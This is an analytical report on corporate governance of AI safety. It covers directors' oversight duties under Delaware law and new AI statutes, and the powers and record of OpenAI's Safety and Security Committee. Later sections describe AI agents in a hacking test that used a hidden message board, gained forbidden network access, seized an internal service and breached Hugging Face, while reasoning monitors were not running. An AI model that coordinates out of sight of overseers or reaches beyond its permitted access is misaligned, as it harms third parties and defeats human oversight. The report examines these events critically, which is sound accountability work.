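Zurn's analysis of two subjects shows that a board can hear about a problem without having a legal duty to intervene. One was "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a manufacturing step. In its 2023 compliance report, Boeing told directors that improper stamping had stayed steady since 2021 and that efforts to reduce it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as an ongoing risk that management was addressing. The other subject was records of removed parts, the kind of record missing for the door plug. Directors had received reports of FAA letters and formal actions, but the shareholders could not show that the board knew what these were about, so she did not count the letters as warnings about missing records.

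The law gives directors a reason to prefer vague reports. A precise report that the company is breaking a particular rule creates a duty to act, while a vague one may not. Directors can't safely avoid information altogether, because they would then lack a reporting system, as Blue Bell's directors did. They are legally safest when they receive regular reports of problems along with management's plans for solving them, even if they don't know whether the plans work.

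Lawyers mostly welcomed the ruling. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read it as narrowing the duty, whereas Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) treats it as a clear statement of existing law. Before the decision, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the case as a chance for the court to expand liability where a company reforms and then fails again, but Zurn did not do so. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, advise companies to have clear committee mandates, routes for escalating problems, and written records of how the board followed them up. Their firm defended Boeing, and their advice is about defending directors in court, an aim that overlaps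 with safety but differs from it.

### Rules that reach the board

The SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule, adopted in July 2023, covers public companies, including Alphabet and Microsoft, and would apply to a private developer once it listed its shares. A company must describe in its annual report how its board oversees cyber risk, name any committee responsible and explain how directors learn about the risks. It must also disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. In May 2025, banking associations petitioned the SEC to withdraw the incident disclosure requirement.

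The SEC's 2022 draft would also have required companies to disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. The SEC dropped this requirement from the final rule, accepting the argument that managers do most of the technical work and that directors with general experience of risk can supervise them. A company must therefore disclose how its board hears about security, but not whether any director knows enough to recognize a misleading answer.

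California's SB 53 is more specific to AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building* records that the law came into force on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main ones: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and reporting critical safety incidents. The published framework must cover internal governance and the security of unreleased model weights. If a large developer fails to follow its own framework, California's attorney general can go to court to seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

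SB 53 also requires a reporting channel through which information can reach directors even if executives would rather leave it out of the board papers. According to PRIA's *California SB 53*, a company must offer an anonymous reporting process, give monthly updates on the status of each report, and brief officers and directors each quarter. Under the statute, the directors receive both the disclosures and the company's responses, but the company does not have to share a disclosure with an officer or director whom it accuses of wrongdoing. The company runs the process itself and only has to open it to employees who work on the most serious safety risks, so it can exclude contractors and many other staff. Because the briefings are quarterly, a problem reported in early January might not reach the directors until the end of March.

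New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be more like California's law. The act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act's main duties fall on the company rather than its directors, but a board would want to know whether staff could recognise and report an incident within 72 hours.

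The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine these developers began in August 2026.

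The Code's chapter on safety and security includes a commitment to allocate responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. A developer normally satisfies the main part of this commitment if it does four things:

- It gives oversight to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- It makes executives responsible for the risks that arise from their own part of the business.
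- It puts a different executive in charge of supporting and monitoring this work, someone who does not also run research or product development.
- It assigns somebody, such as the head of internal audit, to give the overseeing body assurance that the system works.

The people responsible must also have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Of the four sets of rules, the Code comes closest to recommending a dedicated board committee with its own source of assurance. But that source can be an internal unit, and the Code does not require the committee to have its own technical staff.

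### Do the new rules make directors easier to sue?

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim over AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Any prediction therefore depends on how closely a future case would resemble Boeing, Clovis or SolarWinds.

SB 53 removes one obstacle that defeated the SolarWinds shareholders. A developer's promise to protect its weights or keep certain filters running used to be a policy it could choose not to follow. If the promise is in its published framework, breaking it can now violate positive law. Jenner & Block's *Evolving Caremark Duties Related to Cybersecurity Risks* drew a similar lesson from SolarWinds and advised directors to ensure that their companies comply with any binding cybersecurity rules.

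The law may also supply proof of what directors knew. Abrams (2025) suggests that a paper trail of internal complaints and whistleblower reports could support oversight suits. In a hypothetical case, an employee reports in February that a contractor platform lacks filters that the framework requires. The directors receive the report in March and again in June, with a note that management has not acted, and they do nothing. In August someone uses the platform to cause serious harm, and the company loses its largest customers. A shareholder could point to a binding rule, directors who knew that the company was breaking it, and a loss that followed from that breach, so the claim would look much more like Clovis than SolarWinds.

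Most real cases would be less clear. If the June papers had included a plan to install the filters by autumn, Zurn's reasoning in the second Boeing case would favour the directors, even if the plan was slow or inadequate. A quarterly file of several complaints, each with a management response, would probably look like a working system. The new channel could therefore expose directors to liability if they ignore it, but also protect them if they act on it or only appear to.

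Companies also write the frameworks they must follow, so fining them for broken promises gives them a reason to promise less. Most frameworks were already vague about large decisions before SB 53 took effect. The categories of reportable incident are also narrow, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that followed a modest framework and still lost its weights to foreign hackers would be in much the same legal position as Marriott after its data breach.

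Some commentators think directors could be liable without a breach of specific AI law. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* argues that claims over business-critical risks could succeed where voluntary standards indicate a duty to act. This builds on a possibility Glasscock left open, but he gave little weight to the voluntary standards before him. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* focuses on companies that build self-improving AI without adequate monitoring. It argues that because monitoring is expensive, going without it is a deliberate economic choice, which makes bad faith easier to show. But Delaware courts treat choosing how much to spend on a risk as a business decision. The argument would be stronger if the company had promised the monitoring in its published framework.

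The EU rules probably add less. A developer can depart from the Code without automatically breaking the Act, so a plaintiff would have to show a breach of the Act itself. It is also uncertain how far the rules cover internal models. The Next Web reports that the Act's duties to secure a model and report serious incidents apply once the model is on the market, but OpenAI says the main model involved in its breach of Hugging Face was internal and was never on the market. SB 53 covers some internal use, but its category for loss of control requires death or bodily injury, which nobody has reported in this case.

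In the earlier cyber cases, Marriott and SolarWinds were victims of hackers, whereas in this breach OpenAI's own agents ran code on 41 of another company's servers. A court might therefore find it easier to connect the harm to decisions inside OpenAI, which could hurt its directors. Shareholders would still have to show that the directors knew of a specific danger. OpenAI staff noticed models reaching the internet in late May, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue after another alert on 27 June, but this does not establish that the board knew.

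SB 53 probably makes it noticeably easier to claim that directors learned of a clear breach of the company's own framework and let it continue. It has changed the odds little for claims over an ordinary theft of weights or a misleading test. Even a weak claim can be costly if it survives the first stage, as Boeing's settlement showed. A claim over privacy at Meta reached trial in July 2025, perhaps the first such claim against a public company's directors to do so, according to an article by Yehonatan Shiman on a Columbia Law School blog. Shareholders had sought $8 billion, and the parties settled on the second day of the trial.

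An oversight claim also needs a shareholder who is willing to sue. A private developer's shareholders are mainly its founders, staff and large investors, who may not want a public fight over safety. People harmed by a model cannot bring an oversight claim unless they own shares. The SSC belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with no shareholders, so the Foundation's directors are even harder to sue. State attorneys general, whose agreements with OpenAI impose separate conditions, are more likely to enforce those directors' duties.

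## What can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee do, and what has it done?

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, six months after directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Altman was one of the four directors on the new committee. The others were Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the board, Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee also included five of the company's technical leaders, among them the heads of security and preparedness (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

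Directors on this first committee could directly question the people responsible for safety testing. But all five technical leaders worked for Altman, who was helping to oversee his own decisions.

In September 2024, after the review, OpenAI made the SSC independent of management. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were the other members. Altman, Taylor and the technical leaders were no longer listed as members. Instead, the company's leadership would brief the committee, and its members would have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. The change removed a conflict of interest, but it probably also widened the information gap, because the directors now depended more on what executives told them. OpenAI reported that the committee had already reviewed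 the safety tests of o1, a new reasoning model, but did not report that the committee had asked for any changes.

### The powers in the 2025 agreements

The committee nearly lost its authority over the company soon afterwards. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business. In December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, while the nonprofit concentrated on charitable work. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the change, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the plan would have given the nonprofit no more say over the business than any minority shareholder.

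The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law, let OpenAI's revised recapitalization plan go ahead in October 2025 after the company accepted 20 conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) leaves the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice announced a parallel statement of no objection in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

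Under these agreements, the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. It oversees the "processes and practices" that the PBC and the companies it controls use to develop and deploy models safely. It can also require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

The table compares these powers with OpenAI's earlier descriptions. The row for April 2025 comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

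| Date | How the committee learns about risks | What it can do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five technical leaders belong to it | Recommend action to the full board |
| September 2024 | Leadership briefs it, and it has regular contact with safety and security teams | Delay the release, along with the full board |
| April 2025 | It can require reports from leadership | Review the decision, which the full board can reverse |
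| October 2025 | The Foundation has a right of access to the PBC's research, models and employees | Require safeguards or halt the release itself |

The committee's power may have grown less than the table suggests. The agreements describe its authority as "consistent with current practice", and an unpublished document from September 2024 apparently already defined that practice.

The agreements are also clearer about releases than about earlier stages. The committee oversees development, which suggests some authority over training and internal use, but the strongest measure named in the text is halting a release. It is uncertain whether the committee could stop a training run or a hazardous test, although several of the worst recent incidents happened at those stages. It is also unclear which releases need its attention. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee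 oversees "major model releases", so someone has to decide what counts as major.

The SSC belongs to a separate organisation, so it needs legal authority over the PBC. The agreements provide for a contract that gives it a right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a second review of the restructuring, said that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about this contract. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, write that the PBC's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". Outsiders therefore could not tell who was right if executives and the committee disagreed about whether, for example, a cut in monitoring needed the committee's approval.

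### Why the chair only observes the company's board

The case for using a committee of the Foundation's board is that its directors owe their duties to the Foundation's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human abilities) benefits all of humanity. The PBC's directors have to consider shareholders' financial interests in most decisions, though the agreements forbid them to do so on safety and security. Shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but they cannot remove the Foundation's directors. The drawback is that a committee of the PBC's board would have been simpler, since the PBC builds the models.

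The agreements keep Kolter, the SSC's chair, off the PBC's board but let him observe all its meetings. He can hear what executives tell the company's directors about a launch and compare it with what they tell his committee. He has no vote at those meetings, but this matters less because the SSC can itself stop the launch.

Even the Foundation has a financial stake in the PBC. It received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The temptation is weaker than a personal stake would be, because the money would go to charity, but a conscientious director might well be swayed by how much medical research it could fund.

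### Who supplies the committee's information

Most of what the SSC learns about a model starts with two documents that staff write under the Preparedness Framework. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do, and the Safeguards Report covers the protections around it. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, which recommends whether to deploy the model, test it further or add safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The SSC can then review that decision and demand more information.

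OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can also make decisions without the group, which cannot "filibuster". So the chief executive picks the advisers, decides whether to follow their advice and leads the management that briefs the SSC. An adviser who wanted to tell the SSC that leadership had overruled the group would be bypassing the people who decide on reappointments.

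The framework requires OpenAI to document the reports that the advisory group receives, as well as its decisions and reasoning. A director who compared these records with the final decisions could find each case in which Altman rejected his advisers' recommendation. The records would be less useful for finding problems that the original testers missed. OpenAI commissions outside tests when it judges that a launch warrants them, and the advisory group can choose whether to seek independent opinions, so the SSC cannot count on having either.

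In July 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework and whose head had once sat on the SSC. The company described this as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners, counts Preparedness as the fourth safety team OpenAI has dissolved in roughly two years, after Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. The head of safety systems announced his departure around the same time.

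OpenAI was still testing models against the framework's cyber threshold in August, so dissolving the team did not necessarily end its work. But the change may make responsibility harder for a committee of outsiders to trace. While the team existed, Kolter could ask one person why a test had changed or a report was late. After a reorganisation, directors first have to work out who is responsible for each test, and they can easily miss gaps between teams. It is unclear whether the SSC reviewed the plan to dissolve the team beforehand, though the decision seems to fall within the "processes and practices" that the committee oversees.

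### The delays that Kolter described

The best evidence that the SSC has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a case in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, challenged its turn towards profit. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the trial transcript as recalling "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked questions or requested more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He also testified that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

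Kolter was in a position to know about the delays, and there is little reason to doubt that they happened. But OpenAI had an interest in showing the court that its nonprofit still had real control, and the testimony is too brief to establish how much difference the committee made.

The informal delays may be better evidence of the committee's everyday work than the two formal ones. They suggest that directors read their papers closely enough to notice when something was missing. They also gave executives a good reason to send better papers, since thin ones could delay a launch. Asking for data is more useful than asking for reassurance, because someone with Kolter's training can check data. But if the committee often needed more information just before its final review, it was also often getting incomplete papers late in the process.

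The public does not know which models the two formal requests concerned, how long the delays lasted, what worried the committee or who found the problem in each case. Kolter's description would fit both a two-day wait for missing paperwork and a two-month wait for a new safeguard. Who found the problem matters because a warning in management's own papers would be evidence that executives pass on bad news, while a discovery by Kolter in the results would be evidence that an expert director can catch what executives leave out. If management would have delayed the model anyway, the committee's request made little difference.

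The lack of pushback is just as hard to interpret. Executives may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the company little harm. To tell which is true, it would help to know how many launches the committee reviewed and whether any delay annoyed an important customer or let a competitor release first.

All of this predates the disclosure in July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the breach. As of 10 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

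### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain's second review, published in September 2026 and signed by five people from two advocacy groups, is the most detailed public assessment of the SSC. The signatories rate OpenAI as compliant with the condition that lets the committee halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony, and presume that it has kept most of the other terms about the committee. Their main doubt is whether the SSC has the people and the independence from OpenAI to use its powers well.

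All of the SSC's members are part-time directors, and the reviewers found no public evidence that anyone supports them full-time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, for grantmaking and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". His answer suggests that he thinks of safety as mainly the PBC's job, but it does not prove that the SSC lacks help.

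The SSC may have help that outsiders cannot see. The PBC must provide the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge, under a contract that OpenAI has not published. When the committee began in 2024, the company also planned to consult outside security experts to support its work. But a PBC employee on loan to the committee might later return to working for the executives whose tests they had examined, so it would matter who could dismiss the committee's helpers as well as how many there were.

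The boards also overlapped almost completely. Until September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter sat on the PBC's board too, so the other three SSC members whom OpenAI had named in 2024 owed duties to both organisations. The agreements require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, which may help them notice a conflict but does not remove it. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

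Personal investments add to the problem. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that D'Angelo had a stake in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. There is no evidence that this influenced his work on the SSC. But suppliers gain when OpenAI grows quickly, and the SSC has the power to slow the company down, so its members would do better to avoid such investments.

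### Paul Christiano joins the committee

The Foundation answered part of this criticism within weeks. On 9 September 2026 it announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and would observe the PBC's board without a vote, as Kolter does. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* lists a condition of the agreements that at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, must not sit on the PBC's board after the first year. Christiano's appointment met this condition about six weeks before the deadline. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve only on the Foundation's board, and they hold two of the SSC's five seats if the rest of the committee is unchanged.

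His expertise probably matters more than the arithmetic. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. He is unlikely to accept that a model "tested below the threshold" without asking how hard the testers tried, and he can follow a technical answer without an executive explaining it.

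In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He was encouraged by how seriously the other SSC members took the problem. Still, he urged outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", though the committee has so far given them very little to verify.

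*OpenAI Report Card*, written by campaigners, suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move, since it came during an uproar over the company's safety. That may be partly true, but his vote and his questions count regardless of why OpenAI wanted him. His time is a more practical concern, because he remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He can tell the committee that a test needs repeating, but he can't run every doubtful test himself, and his appointment doesn't define the committee's scope.

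Outside testers could do some of that work. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This could be a large improvement for the SSC if it receives their findings unedited. If management summarises the findings first, the committee will still depend on the same executives, though they will have more to report.

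### Astra and the missing documents

The hardest decision within the committee's powers so far probably concerned Astra, a model that OpenAI released at the start of September 2026. The Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, roughly the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

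That plan became outdated in August, when OpenAI paused work over Astra's cyber capabilities and announced that it would rewrite the framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then designated Astra as critical for cyber and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, without having published the new rules. It released the model within about a week. The SSC has the final say over releases, so it presumably approved this one or at least chose not to stop it.

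The committee's members may have had good reasons, but there seems to be no public account of what persuaded them. OpenAI had described protections for Astra that included isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. The published framework contained no standard for judging whether these protections were enough, so the directors had to decide that for a single model while the company was waiting to launch it, which a safety framework is supposed to prevent.

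The revised framework had apparently still not appeared by early December, although OpenAI had promised to review the document at least once a year. The April 2025 version seems to be the latest, and it is out of date on the committee. It describes the SSC as part of a single OpenAI board and lets that board reverse decisions, but it doesn't mention the committee's own authority to halt a release. It also leaves changes to the framework to the advisory group and leadership, although OpenAI had promised in September 2024 that the SSC would approve the rules for launching models.

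OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which makes it easier for regulators to hold the company to it than to the first. OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the framework and present the important ones to the SSC "for oversight", which is less than approval. For EU purposes, the board of an Irish subsidiary oversees the risks instead of the SSC. The attorneys general gave the SSC the power to stop releases, but its role under this framework is mostly to be kept informed.

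The annual mission report should have been another source. The agreements require the PBC to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. The Not For Private Gain coalition had found none by September, and none seems to have appeared by early December. The coalition had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had delayed models, what staff and money it had, and how it learned about safety incidents. OpenAI could probably meet the requirement without answering any of these questions, because the report only has to cover progress towards the mission in general.

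The attorneys general can question OpenAI in private. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet them at least quarterly, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year, but this schedule doesn't guarantee a meeting with the SSC. California has a stronger tool in its investigation of OpenAI, which the attorney general's office confirmed to Aguilar and Bracy's coalition in response to a records request. Investigators could seek the committee's minutes and find out what happened in the two formal delays, though they might never publish their findings.

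## How have warnings travelled inside OpenAI, and did they reach its directors?

If California's investigators obtain the SSC's minutes, they could also learn which staff warnings reached the committee. Everyone else has to rely on statements by former directors, OpenAI's own account of a breach, press reports of internal emails, and a letter from three researchers the company dismissed. Most of these people have a reputation or a decision to defend, but their accounts still allow a fairly detailed history of 2022 to 2023, before the SSC existed, and of the summer of 2026, when it was two years old.

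### ChatGPT and the missing safety approvals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an outside director at the time, told the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board beforehand and that it learned of the release on Twitter. She must have meant the outside directors, because three executives also sat on the board: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

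Altman replied that he strongly disagreed with her recollection. He said that ChatGPT had started as a low-key research preview, using a model that had been available to customers for months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. Both accounts could be largely true. Executives who expected a minor launch had little reason to tell the board about it, and ChatGPT's later success doesn't make their silence dishonest. But the outside directors heard only about what executives considered important, and here the executives badly underestimated the product.

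Toner's other complaint was that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. This is harder to put down to a difference in judgement. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described two incidents from the winter of 2022 in her 2025 book *The Optimist*. In one, Altman told directors that a joint safety board run with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. In the other, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting. The outside directors found out because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterwards.

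Toner could check the claim about the three enhancements because it referred to records that somebody else could read. Nobody had told the directors about the test in India, so they had no claim to check. They learned of it only because an employee happened to meet a director and was willing to speak.

The complaints that led the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023 also reached it by an unofficial route. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* mentions a list of 20 times Sutskever reportedly believed Altman had misled executives. It also reports an allegation that Altman made one director falsely believe that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner removed. In an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors and sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He said he had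 not sent it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussion.

Much of Sutskever's evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he acknowledged that he had not checked some of it with the other people involved. His memo bypassed the chief executive, but its claims were second-hand and the directors had nobody of their own to verify them. They acted within days, and almost all the staff turned against them.

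### What the WilmerHale review settled

After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's "conduct did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board.

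Toner and McCauley issued a critical statement soon afterwards and later repeated their complaints in *The Economist*. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the new directors, rejected the claims in a reply there and said they had found Altman forthcoming.

WilmerHale's conclusion is about whether the directors had to remove Altman. A chief executive could give a board wrong information about a safety approval without having to be dismissed for it, so the published finding neither confirms nor refutes Toner's account. The new directors could have settled much of the dispute by publishing the safety board's approvals alongside the minutes of the meeting, but OpenAI released only the summary. Staff may also have withheld information from the investigators. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share it confidentially.

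### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

Management did tell the board about a security breach in the same period. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that executives informed staff and the board in April. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without government ties.

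The public learned of the breach in July 2024, more than a year after the directors did. This is the clearest documented case of management telling OpenAI's board bad security news, though the directors would probably have found out anyway, since the whole staff heard about the intrusion. It is unclear how much executives told the board about the weaknesses that allowed it.

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner said that while he was a researcher at OpenAI, he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing model weights or research secrets. He said that colleagues and some leaders told him the memo was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of directors, who then pressed management about security. According to Aschenbrenner, the company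 responded by giving him a formal warning for having gone to the board.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said managers had told him that he was being fired rather than warned again because of the security memo. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure and said it had told the board about the 2023 intrusion before he joined.

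*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz's blog commentary on later events, treats the claim of a pretext as credible, but nobody has published the documents that would prove it. If Aschenbrenner is right, the memo worked as a warning should, because directors read it and questioned management, but he was later fired. Managers had accepted the same criticism when he sent it to them, so other employees could reasonably have concluded that the offence was taking it to directors.

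### Signs that stalled before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test that OpenAI ran without its usual safeguards. The chronology in an OpenAI technical report shows that staff had noticed related behaviour several times before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
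|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has described no response at the time |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to agents in the hacking test, and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, blocked known weaknesses and, on 6 July, told the software's maker |
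| 7 July | No new sign | Hacking tests resumed |
| 17 July | Staff learned that Hugging Face had suffered a breach | They asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents and then to Hugging Face | They stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

The agents compromised Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, a few days after testing resumed. As late as 17 July, OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible fellow victim.

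Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having both missed signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, responders understood that agents were communicating through the software service and using it to get at other parts of the network, but judged that the problem could wait. By 5 July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, so what responders had established had not reached the people deciding whether testing could restart.

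Those leaders therefore dealt with an outage and a set of software flaws. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board, the most visible evidence of how the agents were behaving. The agents built another board on 8 July.

OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The equivalent sentence in the technical report, published the same day, uses "could have" instead of "should have". Each decision may have looked reasonable to the people making it, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking and an alert about a model probing a network could look like a test going well.

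Some information never reached anyone because OpenAI did not run its existing automated monitors, which read models' written reasoning, on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Better escalation could not have passed on an alert that was never generated, although someone could have warned that the monitors were not running.

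It is also uncertain how high up the company the signs got, because OpenAI has not named the leaders who were in charge on 5 July. They could have been middle managers, or could have included the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, in which case at least one executive knew that something had taken over an internal service.

### Who investigated OpenAI's response

Two nonprofit research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently but did not examine how OpenAI's staff had responded. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to what the agents did and why, and excluded the company's safeguards, internal investigation and plans for repair (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Nearly all of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts they received came from 7 to 13 July, after the sighting in May and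 the decision on 27 June.

The work was valuable within those limits. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they took no payment and published 91 pages, compared with 37 in the company's technical report. But those 91 pages would not give a director an independent account of why warnings had stalled.

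OpenAI's own report also gives little detail on this point. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that it included no reasoning by OpenAI employees. The public knows what the on-call staff advised on 27 June, but not whom they consulted, whether they felt free to stop an expensive test, or whether anyone disagreed. A board would need those answers to decide whether the remedy was better training, clearer authority or a different person in charge.

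OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. Responders now have 30 minutes to show that a most-severe alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This rule addresses the decision of 27 June quite directly. But in its summary of the changes, the company did not say when an alert should reach the SSC.

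### Warnings that executives had

Executives received a broader warning months before the breach. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report of 29 September 2026, describes emails in which two employees told top executives that the newest models lacked appropriate monitoring during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures in response.

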